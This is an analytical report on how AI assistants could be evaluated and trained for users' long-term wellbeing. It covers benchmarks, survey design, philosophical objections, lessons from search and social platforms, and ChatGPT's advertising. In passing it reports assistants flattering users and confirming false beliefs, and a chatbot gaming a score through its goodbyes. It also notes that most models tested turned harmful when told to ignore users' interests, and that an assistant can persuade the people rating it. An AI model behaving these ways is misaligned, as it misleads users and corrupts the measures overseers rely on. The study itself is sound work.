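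The models also varied much more in how often they avoided harmful behaviour than in how often they showed desirable behaviour. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided harmful behaviour in 68.4 percent of the relevant conversations and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 29.8 percent, while rates of desirable behaviour ranged only from 59.2 to 75.1 percent. A company that tested only for desirable behaviour, such as warmth and useful suggestions, would miss most of the difference between models.

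These rates describe behaviour under pressure, so they are weak evidence of how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. Reviewers from the project rated a sample of the conversations and found that the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71 percent of them. The choice of judge may also have affected the results, because a model can favour responses that resemble its own. Luna, which judged the conversations, came second on both overall scores, behind another GPT-5.6 model.

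Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also asked 19 outside experts to check samples. The experts' majority opinion matched Luna's judgment in 83.3 percent of the cases they reviewed. But on four metrics where several experts rated the same conversations, pairs of experts agreed only 44 to 73 percent of the time. A company that optimized for these metrics would be training toward standards that specialists disagree on.

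In one of the published failures, a simulated user asked Terra to help him choose between a stable but stagnant job and an offer in another city, with better prospects but higher costs and less contact with family. Terra offered a way to compare them. The user grew frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and Terra told him, "Turn down this offer." The benchmark treats this as taking over the user's decision. Terra did sound more certain than it had reason to be, as it later admitted, but a real person who asks repeatedly for an opinion may be glad to get one, both at the time and a year later.

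Another metric checks whether the assistant avoids inviting the user to keep talking or come back. The models passed in only 1.7 percent of conversations. Either nearly every model encourages longer conversations, or the metric also counts ordinary offers of help as failures. To find out, a company would have to read the transcripts, which ImpactBench allows.

Other benchmarks assess single replies. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores models on seven areas of life, including relationships, finances and faith. No model reached 90 out of 100, the benchmark's threshold for strong performance, in all seven. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) argues that the models' apparent neutrality is a default it calls "Procedural Secularism", and introduces a Christian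 version of the test. A reply to someone considering divorce could score well on one version and badly on the other. A flourishing score therefore measures agreement with a particular account of the good life, which the user may not share.

HumaneBench tests how easily instructions can change a model's treatment of users. Building Humane Technology gave 15 models 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, many models scored higher when told to put humane principles first. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that 67 percent became harmful after a simple instruction to ignore people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to treat users well. Newer models have since replaced these, but the risk still matters wherever a business can write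 hidden instructions for an assistant it offers to customers.

None of these benchmarks follows people after a conversation. Their value depends on whether the behaviours they reward lead to help that people later endorse. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know the long-term consequences. A company could check by scoring ten versions of its assistant on a benchmark and comparing the scores with how each version's users judged its help a month later. With only ten versions, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

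### A follow-up survey in numbers

Suppose a company asks users, a month after they took some personal advice, whether they are glad they took it. With version A, 68 percent are glad, and the company hopes version B will raise this to 70 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and no more than a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The number of answers it needs from each version's users is approximately:

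Answers = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.68 × 0.32 + 0.70 × 0.30] / (0.70 − 0.68)² ≈ 8,400

If 5 percent of users answer, the company has to invite 168,000 people per version. Detecting a larger effect, such as a rise from 68 to 75 percent, would take about 650 answers, or 13,000 invitations. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

Sending more survey invitations does not help if satisfied people are more willing to answer. Suppose 6 percent of glad users reply but only 3 percent of regretful ones do. Of every 10,000 users of version A, 6,800 are glad and 408 of them answer, while 3,200 are regretful and 96 of them answer. The company's survey then shows that 81 percent of users are glad, when the true share is 68 percent.

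It can still compare the two versions if their users respond in the same pattern. The odds of being glad, meaning the number of glad users divided by the number of regretful ones, change as follows:

Observed odds = true odds × (response rate of glad users / response rate of regretful users)

If both versions have the same response rates, the last term is 2 for each, so the better version still leads, but by 1.4 points instead of 2. The company now needs about 12,000 answers per version and nearly 240,000 invitations.

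The comparison fails if the versions also affect who answers, for instance because A drives away more of the people it served badly.

| Version | Response rate of regretful users | Truly glad | Glad among those who answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 percent | 70 percent | 82.4 percent |
| A | 3 percent | 68 percent | 81.0 percent |
| A | 2.5 percent | 68 percent | 83.6 percent |

In the last row, the worse version appears better. The order reverses once the response rate of A's regretful users falls below about 2.73 percent. At that point A's overall response rate is 4.95 percent instead of 5.04, and the company can't tell from such a small drop which users are responding less.

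A better design recruits people before assigning them a version. Those who agree to a follow-up may be unusual, but equally so in both groups. The company can then pay them to answer, as Luettgau's team did when it kept about 95 percent of its participants. At that rate, the company would need about 17,700 people to get 8,400 answers for each of two versions. Paying them $5 each would cost about $88,000, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can easily afford.

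Even then, the missing 5 percent leave some doubt. If every missing user of B were regretful and every missing user of A were glad, B would need a lead of more than 5 points among those who answered to be better across all users. This pattern is unlikely, but a company that reports a 2-point improvement should also report how many people dropped out of each group.

### Objections to optimizing for wellbeing

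Anderson and colleagues answer four opposing views: that ordinary preference training is the right default, that measuring long-term outcomes is impractical or threatens privacy, that wellbeing training is paternalistic, and that companies can fix the problem through product design without changing training. Denton and colleagues raise a further difficulty, that an assistant is only one of many influences on a person's life.

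Random assignment solves part of this attribution problem because the other influences balance out over a large group, but many people use more than one assistant. If users get only 40 percent of their AI advice from the company, an improvement that would have added 2 points might add only 0.8, and the company would need about 53,000 answers per version instead of 8,400. Effects on whole communities are even harder to detect, because a user of version A may live or work with users of version B. The company would have to assign entire schools or workplaces to one version.

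Critics worry about privacy because a useful follow-up may concern an illness, a debt or a divorce. The optional mode that Anderson and colleagues propose would collect little data, and a company can ask a single question about regret without anyone there reading the conversation. For more protection, users' phones could replace half of all answers with a random yes or no before sending them. Nobody could then be sure what any individual had said, but the company could still estimate the average. Small changes would be harder to detect, however. A rise from 68 to 70 percent would appear as a rise from 59 to 60, and detecting it would take about 38,000 answers per version.

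An assistant can also learn to raise the new measure without helping users. If the company rewards progress toward goals, the assistant may steer people toward easy goals. Rewarding low regret can make it too cautious. For example, 100 users might each have a one-in-five chance of getting a job they would love. If the assistant encourages all of them to apply, about 20 get the job, and perhaps half of the other 80 regret the wasted effort. If it discourages them all, nobody gets the job, but only ten or so may regret not trying, because the rest never learn what they missed. Training only to minimise regret would favour discouraging them, since about 10 people would have regrets instead of 40.

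Anderson and colleagues suggest training on several separate targets, including truthfulness and the user's agency, with explicit limits on failures such as manipulation. This would make the targets harder to game. For instance, an assistant that told everyone their chances were poor would score lower on truthfulness. The company still has to choose how much weight to give each target, and a lightly weighted one offers little protection.

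The case for keeping ordinary preference training is that it produces assistants most people find pleasant and easy to use, whereas an assistant that pursues users' long-term interests may seem intrusive and drive them away. Anderson and colleagues reply that they want to add a coaching mode and leave the default unchanged. This makes the proposal easier for a company to accept but limits what it can achieve, because many users never change a default setting, and someone who uses the assistant to avoid unwelcome truths has little reason to turn on a coach.

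Supporters of product design argue that a company can add role settings, break reminders and instructions faster than it can change its training. Anderson and colleagues reply that if training still rewards approval, the added features will keep working against the model's habits and may gradually disappear as the company tunes the product. HumaneBench gives some support to the first argument but more to the reply. Many models treated users better when told to, but most stopped behaving well when told to ignore people's interests.

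Paternalism is the hardest of these objections to answer, because any measure of wellbeing includes a view of what is good for people. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish between guidance that users authorize to align their current behavior with their own deeper goals and goals that somebody else sets for them. Anderson and colleagues likewise rely on choice, stated reasons and the user's right to overrule the assistant. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and recommend auditing both.

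Users who choose a mode don't choose how the company measures its success. Two users might both select the coach, one hoping to save her marriage and the other to find the courage to leave his. A company that scored both on the quality of their closest relationship would push the second toward an outcome he didn't want. It would respect both better by asking each at the start what they hoped to achieve.

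The user's right to overrule the coach also limits what the mode can do. A user who turns it on during a calm Sunday can turn it off at midnight on Friday, when he wants to send an angry message to his former partner, though he will at least have heard the objection. Some people might want a setting that takes a day to switch off. A delay the user sets himself is much less paternalistic than one the company imposes, but it still holds him on Friday to what he decided on Sunday.

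### Whether a considered judgment can be the standard

Most of these replies accept that people's informed judgment of their own lives is the right standard, and propose ways to obtain it fairly. Some philosophers doubt the standard itself, and object to the idea of a fully informed adviser in theories such as Railton's.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how a fully informed adviser could know what every possible life would be like. Descriptions may not be enough, because part of what makes a life good or bad is how it feels to live it. Living through the lives one after another does not work either, since each experience changes how the next one feels. Someone who has lived in a large city, for example, cannot find out what it is like to have known only a closed religious community.

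Sobel considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next and remembers them all at the end. She has to compare lives she valued by different standards as she lived them, and she may not have a single correct way to weigh them. He also worries that such an adviser might regard the user's ordinary life much as we would regard life after a severe brain injury, and so be a poor judge of whether the user's life was worth living.

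Connie Rosati raises a related problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People need certain traits to appreciate certain lives. A cautious person may be unable to see what an adventurous life offers without becoming more adventurous, and no one can have every trait at once. An adviser who could appreciate all the options would have a very different personality from the user's, so it is unclear why the user should care what that adviser wants.

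These objections matter for a follow-up survey. The man with the job offer in another city may come to value independence if he moves, or grow closer to his family if he stays, and be glad of his choice either way. A company could find that 80 percent of users are glad whether they were advised to move or to stay. Both groups might be sincere and well informed, but their answers would not show which advice was better.

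The objections have much less force for smaller decisions. To judge whether an assistant explained a lease correctly, a tenant only has to learn what the clause means. To judge advice about an angry message to a former partner, it helps to know how the partner reacted. In such cases, a company can aim for the judgment a user would make after correcting a few specific mistakes, with roughly the same values. For decisions that will change those values, it might do better to assess how the user decided, including whether the assistant gave him the relevant facts, mentioned the serious alternatives and left him free to disagree.

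Another problem is that people may have already adjusted their wishes to what seems possible. The philosopher Jon Elster calls such wishes adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. A woman who cares for her parents full time may tell an assistant that she never really wanted a degree. If the assistant helps her feel content without one, she will report no regret, and a company that measures regret will record a success.

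Laukkonen and colleagues argue against basing training on preferences alone because preferences are unstable. But adapting can be wise, as when someone with a permanent injury loses interest in running and takes up swimming. The swimmer and the carer can look the same in a survey. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the preference would last if the option became available. The assistant could test the carer's preference without assuming it is false by mentioning a part-time course that fits around her day and accepting her answer if she says no.

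Preferences can also adapt to the assistant. Denton and colleagues cite research in which people came to see their own personality as more like that of the chatbot they were using, mostly without noticing. The Claude users who thanked it for confirming false beliefs are an extreme example, because their judgment of its help depended on what it had taught them.

A company can detect some of this by asking both groups to rate the same examples, a method survey researchers call anchoring vignettes. Suppose A's users rate their advice 8.0 out of 10 and B's users rate theirs 7.4. Both groups then rate a few sample replies new to both, and A's users score them 0.9 points higher on average. If that difference reflects a general change in standards, A's lead of 0.6 becomes a deficit of 0.3. The method cannot show which group's standards are better. Users of B may have learned to notice weak advice,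 or they may have become hard to please.

Asking whether people would have agreed beforehand to a change in their preferences is only a partial test of whether the change was good for them. A student who finds poetry boring might refuse to let a teacher change her taste and later be very glad that it changed. Relying only on people's earlier judgment would rule out much of education, but relying only on their later judgment would endorse any influence strong enough to make them approve of it.

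### Four anchors for a later judgment

Since the assistant may have shaped the user's opinion, a company needs something to check that opinion against. It could use the goals the user stated beforehand, the user's judgment after a break from the assistant, the views of people close to them, or observable outcomes.

| Anchor | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Goals stated beforehand | Standards that change during use | People can revise their goals for good reasons |
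| Judgment after a break | Habit and the assistant's daily influence | Changes in belief may outlast the break |
| Views of people close to the user | Problems the user doesn't notice | They have interests of their own |
| Observed outcomes | Biased memory and opinion | Someone must decide which outcomes matter |

Suppose the man choosing between two jobs writes, before discussing the offer with the assistant, that he wants more responsibility and to see his parents every month. A year later, the company can ask whether he has achieved both. This respects his values, and he should write the goals down first because the assistant can influence any he sets with its help. He may later have good reason to drop a goal. If he has found that monthly visits end in arguments, seeing his parents less often doesn't show that the advice was bad. The company should let him revise the list but keep both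 versions, so that it can investigate when many of A's users drop a goal that few of B's users drop.

A break would let him judge the assistant without its daily encouragement. The company could randomly choose when volunteers take two weeks off and compare their opinions with those of people still using it. But in Kirk's trial, people felt sadder about conversations ending when they were about to lose access, so someone who misses the assistant may overrate it at first. A man who believes that his colleagues are plotting against him will probably still believe it after two weeks. And people who can't face a break will not volunteer, though their judgment may most need checking.

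People close to a user can notice changes that he misses. Anderson and colleagues describe press reports in which relatives of people harmed by chatbots had seen them withdraw, lose sleep and grow more grandiose over several weeks. But the sister of the man with the job offer may want him to stay nearby, and so judge any advice to leave as bad. Asking her also reveals that he uses the assistant for personal decisions, and she has not agreed to join the company's research. A user could instead choose who is asked and a single question for them, such as whether he has seemed more or less like himself lately. This suits small studies much better than routine use with millions of people.

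Observed outcomes avoid several of these problems. The company could ask whether the man still has the job, what he earns and how often he travels home. These answers would not settle whether the move was worth it, because he might accept lower pay for work he enjoys. Outcomes are most useful where everyone agrees on what success means, such as passing an exam, fixing a program or paying off a debt. Because bad luck can make a good decision end badly, the company has to compare groups of users rather than judge the advice by one person's result.

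Each anchor fails for a different reason, so agreement among them is more convincing than a high score on any one. If B's users meet more of their original goals, still prefer its help after a break and do better in exams, the company has good grounds to release B. If A leads in its users' own opinions but trails on everything else, A may have changed their standards. If the anchors conflict in some other way, the company will have to make a choice about values, which it ought to publish.

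### What suits evaluation and what suits training

A company can evaluate its assistant with a measure that is not yet good enough for training. An evaluation may be slow and expensive because the company runs it only a few times per release. Training needs many more results, each tied closely enough to a response to show what the model should change. It also needs a measure that is much harder to game, since the model may learn a trick that raises its score, as Meta's chatbot did with its goodbyes.

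Companies can already use behavioural benchmarks before release, as long as they treat them as tests of conduct. MIT Media Lab's *Whether AI supports mental health or encourages harm?*, the project's introduction to ImpactBench, suggests tracking which behaviours improve or worsen between versions. This is sensible because a company has a reason to delay a new version that flatters users far more often than the old one in the same scenarios, even without knowing how much harm the flattery would do. The overall score is less helpful because it combines privacy, creativity, pet names and legal advice in proportions that no particular user chose.

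The company can also run follow-up panels now by recruiting users in advance, assigning them versions at random, and asking about a specific piece of advice and the goals they wrote down. It should treat personal advice, study and work separately, since a gain in one could hide a loss in another. General scales such as PERMA belong in occasional large trials, where they might reveal serious effects that the narrower questions miss. Finding no measurable change on such a scale would be weak evidence that an assistant was harmless.

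The best candidates for training are outcomes that the company can verify and the assistant cannot easily achieve through persuasion, such as whether code still works after a month or a student can solve a new problem alone. Hindsight feedback has worked on this kind of task, where a fact shows whether the help was good. The specific behaviours that Anderson and colleagues would reward in single replies could be added once studies link them to advice people endorse later. Benchmark scores are not yet suitable for training, because a model could learn to perform the listed behaviours mechanically.

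Measures of regret, life satisfaction and relatives' opinions should not be used in training yet. They are slow, they depend on who answers, and the assistant can influence them. Anderson and colleagues similarly would use follow-ups first for evaluation, and for training only after validation. Validating regret would mean showing, across several releases, that versions whose users reported less regret also did better on goals and observed outcomes, and that they had not reduced regret by discouraging people from taking worthwhile risks.

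## What earlier online platforms found when they tried

Years before today's AI assistants, search engines, video sites and social networks faced a similar choice between pursuing immediate clicks and trying to keep people satisfied for years. They had enough users to measure the difference. Optimists about assistants cite Google, which showed fewer ads and reported that its business benefited. Skeptics cite social media companies, which chose posts by how likely people were to react to them. Most of the public measurements date from 2011 to 2023, and the products have changed since.

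### How people learn to ignore ads

A search engine that adds ads to its results page usually gets more ad clicks right away. If the ads are poor, people slowly start to pay less attention to them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. If the ads are good, people pay more attention over time. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured these changes. An ordinary A/B test doesn't separate them from the direct effect of the extra ads, which is often much larger and varies with the season and with other changes to the system.

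The researchers first tried ending each test with a period in which both groups saw the same ads. Any difference in clicks during that period had to come from what the groups had seen before. But this gave no results until the test was over, sometimes after several months. So each day Google also picked a new group of browsers that normally showed the usual ads and gave them the extra ads for that day only. The researchers compared these users with people who had seen the extra ads for months. Both groups saw the same kind of page that day and differed only in what they had seen before, so the researchers could measure users' learning while the test was still running.

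In an invented example, the usual page gets 100 ad clicks per 10,000 searches. That rate rises to 120 among people who have seen extra ads for one day, but falls to 95 among people who have seen them for three months. A short test would show a gain of nearly 20 percent, although the lasting effect is a loss of 5 percent.

Hohnhold and his co-authors followed ten changes to Google's ads and found that people's willingness to click moved toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. A curve of this kind has the form:

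Effect after t days = final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here h is the half-life, the number of days until half of the final effect appears. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the learning depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including each ad's relevance and the quality of the page it linked to. Google could therefore estimate the long-term effect of many changes from figures collected in a short test.

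In 2011, the company acted on these results by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Their claim is more credible because they worked in Google's search ads group, which had an obvious interest in showing more ads.

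The optimistic argument held here because people learned quickly and Google lost money when they did. Someone who clicks a poor ad usually finds out within seconds and will see thousands more ads. Google measured willingness to click, which didn't require knowing what anyone would endorse on reflection. A person may go on clicking relevant ads for things they later wish they hadn't bought. The decision is more than ten years old, so it is weak evidence of how Google balances ads against satisfaction today.

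In two other cases from search, a company that counted only searches could have mistaken a change for an improvement. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports that people who saw the most ads made about 3 percent more searches (0.17 more each than the usual 5.14), but their daily engagement, measured separately, was about 2 percent lower. In the other case, Microsoft's search engine Bing made its results worse on purpose. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that users at first worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

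### Changes of metric at Facebook and YouTube

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by the "meaningful social interactions" they were likely to produce, with the aim of promoting contact between people. A ranking system can't measure whether an exchange is meaningful, so Facebook's system predicted visible reactions such as comments and shares instead.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on published figures, leaked Facebook documents and staff experience at several platforms. In one 2018 test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. A 2019 document reports barely significant or nonsignificant effects on satisfaction with the feed and on whether it showed people who mattered to the user. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference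 in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. If the two groups were about equal in size, the survey had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. Any average benefit was therefore probably very small, though a few people could have gained or lost much more.

Facebook's metric favoured posts with higher predicted engagement, but a 2019 internal analysis found that these posts were significantly more likely to count as low quality by the company's own scoring system. Until 2021, Facebook still promoted political posts because people were likely to comment on or share them.

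The company also asked people whether particular posts were worth their time. Few users see such a question, so Facebook trained a model to predict everyone's answers and used the predictions in ranking. In a 15-day test in 2020, adding the predictions to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12 percent. But "worth your time" is a low bar, and people tend to give nearly everything four or five out of five. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated with people's actual answers at only about 0.2, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation.

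In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to combine clicks with watch time, which a misleading title is less likely to raise. Clicks fell, but the company reported higher long-term retention. It later added satisfaction surveys and trained a model to predict how people who hadn't responded would answer. Because users tended to rate everything highly, one version of the survey offered answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". In 2023 YouTube was still asking people about their experience of its homepage.

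A survey about a video mostly measures momentary satisfaction, although it is a better signal than a click. Some platforms come closer to a later judgment by asking people about their last session when they start the next one. An assistant could do the same, for example by asking the user who wanted advice about a former partner how things turned out. But like other follow-ups, this misses people who never come back.

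Several platforms found that usage itself changed direction after the first results. Sigerson and Cunningham's papers include the following cases.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from one group's ranking | After a month, this group saw about 0.4 percent more posts | After two years, the group was less active |
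| YouTube showed fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5 percent | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |

The notification experiment is the best evidence from Facebook for the optimistic view. Facebook tried to send people only relevant notifications. Usage fell at first, so an ordinary test of a week or two would probably have led the company to drop the change. But Meta, Facebook's owner, counted it as a success partly because people eventually used the app more. If usage had never recovered, the company would have had to choose between higher usage and happier users.

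In larger decisions, platforms put usage first. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter all moved from feeds that showed recent posts first to feeds ranked mainly by predicted engagement. When an experiment in 2020 gave some users a mostly chronological feed, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over the following three months. Going back would have cost these companies ad revenue, and it might not have served users better, because the chronological feeds contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

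### What people say they want and what they use

Experiments outside the companies tested whether a feed could follow people's considered wishes. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they ideally would want to. They trained one set of models on each type of answer, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two methods picked different articles.

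| Outcome | Chosen by actual preference | Chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Would click to read the article | 52 percent | 40 percent |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Choosing by ideal preference reduced clicks by 23 percent but raised the amount people said they would pay by 19 percent. A site paid for each click would not prefer this method, but a subscription service might. The gain in willingness to return was small, and nobody had to return or pay, so the experiment can't show whether they would have. Participants also judged immediately after reading whether they were better off, before an article about personal finance, for example, could have helped them save any money.

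The two methods picked the same article for roughly 40 percent of people, assuming the three experimental groups were about equal in size. They agreed this often even though Khambatta and colleagues had selected articles on which actual and ideal preferences tended to differ.

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They asked each user about the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. For each post, users said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the posts the engagement ranking had picked, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political posts they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political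 posts that the engagement ranking picked were also much angrier.

The gap was therefore small on average and concentrated in one kind of content. Similarly, people's immediate and considered judgments of an assistant agree more often on programming than on personal advice. When the team then selected posts that each user had said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because this removed posts from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Selecting posts by what people say they want can therefore remove posts they dislike without challenging their prejudices.

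The study describes Twitter before it became X in July 2023. More recent work suggests that a feed can improve without becoming less pleasant. Northwestern University (2026) reports on an experimental feed that gave less weight to very frequent posters and toxic posts and more to constructive discussion. The feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

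*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates how much use people regret or wish they could avoid. It attributes 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. The estimate comes from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults and covers Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so it includes some use that most people wouldn't call social media.

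The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 39 percent while the payments lasted and was still 8 percent lower six weeks after they stopped, which suggests that using these apps is partly a habit. Other participants could set daily time limits on their own phones. Although they weren't paid to do so, 89 percent used the feature, and their use fell by 16 percent over 12 weeks. The researchers then used both results in a model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems.

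This resembles the unwanted part of a session in Kleinberg's model of impulsive and deliberate selves, but here the researchers tried to measure it. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and it is an average across participants who differed widely. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. *Digital Addiction*, a working paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), also found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems. A platform that offered limits only to those who asked for them would therefore miss some people who needed them.

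People still valued most of their use. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. A product can therefore be worth having even if people use it too much. In March 2026, despite both companies' earlier work on satisfaction, a verdict in the California case K.G.M. v. Meta found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms.

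### Retention in place of long-term value

When platforms talk about the long term, they usually mean how much people will use the service later. Sigerson's paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Its main example is predicting how many people will use a service daily in six months from what users do in the first seven days of a test. According to the paper, a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change being tested would be to the model or its standing instructions.

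Such forecasts can be difficult because people change their habits slowly. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use can take about a month to reach half its full size. If the effect follows the curve given earlier, only 15 percent of it appears in the first week and 28 percent in the first two. A change that will eventually raise daily use by 0.5 percent will have raised it by only 0.14 percent after two weeks, and the company needs about 13 times as many users to detect that as to detect the full effect.

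The direction of an effect is usually easier to predict. In 95 percent of 200 tests at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. This seems to weaken the case for long tests of business results, but neither the early nor the later results show whether anyone endorsed the product.

The exceptions also matter more for assistants than their rarity suggests. Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals are most common when a platform changes the quality of its content, raises revenue aggressively or changes its prices. Making an assistant more candid is closer to a change in quality than to a new button or page colour. Companies also tend to stop ordinary tests with very bad early results, so they seldom find out whether an unpopular change would have helped in the long run.

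Retention has been a useful target in some cases. Over months or years, it led Facebook to send fewer notifications and YouTube to move away from tabloid videos, and people probably appreciated both changes. But retention supports better content only to the extent that such content brings people back. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes on posts made people 2 percent less likely to report comparing themselves unfavourably with others. A company guided only by retention would have had no reason to make this change unless it also increased use. OpenAI similarly treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

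Platforms know they are using a substitute, and some have tried to improve it. Meta now uses its past experiments to build models that predict the long-term effects of new ones. Better forecasts of later use will help a company reach that target, but the company can't learn from them whether later use is the right target.

### How far assistants resemble these platforms

Several differences favour assistants. Many of their users pay a flat monthly fee instead of seeing ads, so the company has less reason to prolong a session than a company running a feed does. The payments in Khambatta's experiment were hypothetical, but participants' answers suggest that people may pay more for a service they think works in their interest.

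Users can also check some of an assistant's work. A programmer whose code fails learns to distrust the assistant, much as a searcher learns to ignore poor ads. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner has no similar chance to learn. Google's success is therefore good evidence for coding and factual questions but poor evidence for personal advice.

The quality of an AI assistant's replies is harder to monitor because conversations are private. A platform can have people rate a popular video once and apply the rating everywhere the video appears. It can also check whether people who usually disagree both like a post, which several platforms found to be a sign of quality. An assistant writes a new reply for one person, so no other readers can judge it. Milli's team could collect what Twitter would have shown each user, but outsiders can't easily see a representative sample of private conversations.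 The company can have a language model rate the replies, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude conversations.

People tell an assistant much more about what they want than they tell a feed. A user can say that she wants to finish her thesis herself, while a video site has to infer her goals from what she watches. Usually, at most a few percent of people use the controls that platforms offer. An internal Meta document from 2021 reported that 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. An assistant could get more people to use a setting, such as the coaching mode that Anderson's team proposes, by suggesting it during a conversation.

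An assistant may also have more influence than a feed over how people judge it. It can defend its advice, respond to each doubt and shape the user's account of what happened afterwards, whereas a feed mostly chooses among things other people have made and can't explain to an unhappy user why a post was worth seeing. The kinds of surveys that helped Facebook and YouTube may therefore be less reliable for assistants, because an assistant can persuade the person rating it.

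Finally, long tests are harder to run on a product that changes quickly. Facebook saw the harm from weaker quality signals only after two years, and in that time a company may replace its assistant's model several times. It could still keep one rule constant across models, such as a standing instruction to give a small group of users more candid feedback, and compare that group with other users after each release. Each model might follow the instruction differently, so a change in the result might come from the model rather than from users' experience. But the company would at least have users who had received more candid feedback for more than a few weeks, and could ask what they thought of it as well as tracking how often they came back.

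## How revenue pressure has affected developers' conduct

Facebook and YouTube both asked people whether they were satisfied, but often based their larger decisions on usage. Skeptics expect AI companies to do the same once they need the money. ChatGPT's advertising business is the best-documented test of this prediction because OpenAI published its promises before showing the first ad, which lets anyone compare them with what it did next.

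### How ads came to ChatGPT

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads "a last resort" for the company and said he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* (2026) recounts that by January 2026 he was saying that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it. He had changed his mind but broken no promise, since he had never ruled ads out. OpenAI also had to cover the cost of serving free users, who make up more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*.

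OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), along with five principles. Ads would support its mission by making AI available to more people. They would not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalization and would always have some way to avoid ads. Finally, OpenAI said it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

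OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States who used the free plan or Go, a plan that costs $8 a month. The company said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would choose ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. Ads would be labelled and appear separately from the answer. Users on the free plan could opt out of ads, but would then get fewer messages a day.

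OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. The company first charged $60 per thousand ad views and required advertisers to commit at least $200,000. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reports that the price fell to as little as $25 within nine weeks and that OpenAI later cut the minimum to $50,000. At lower prices, OpenAI must show more ads to earn the same revenue. If it charged only by views, it would need about 17 billion views to earn $1 billion at $60 per thousand, and 40 billion at $25.

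| Time in 2026 | Annualized ad revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Over $100 million | A company spokesperson |
| End of August | $1 billion | OpenAI's announcement |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | Sarah Friar, chief financial officer |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | Sarah Friar |

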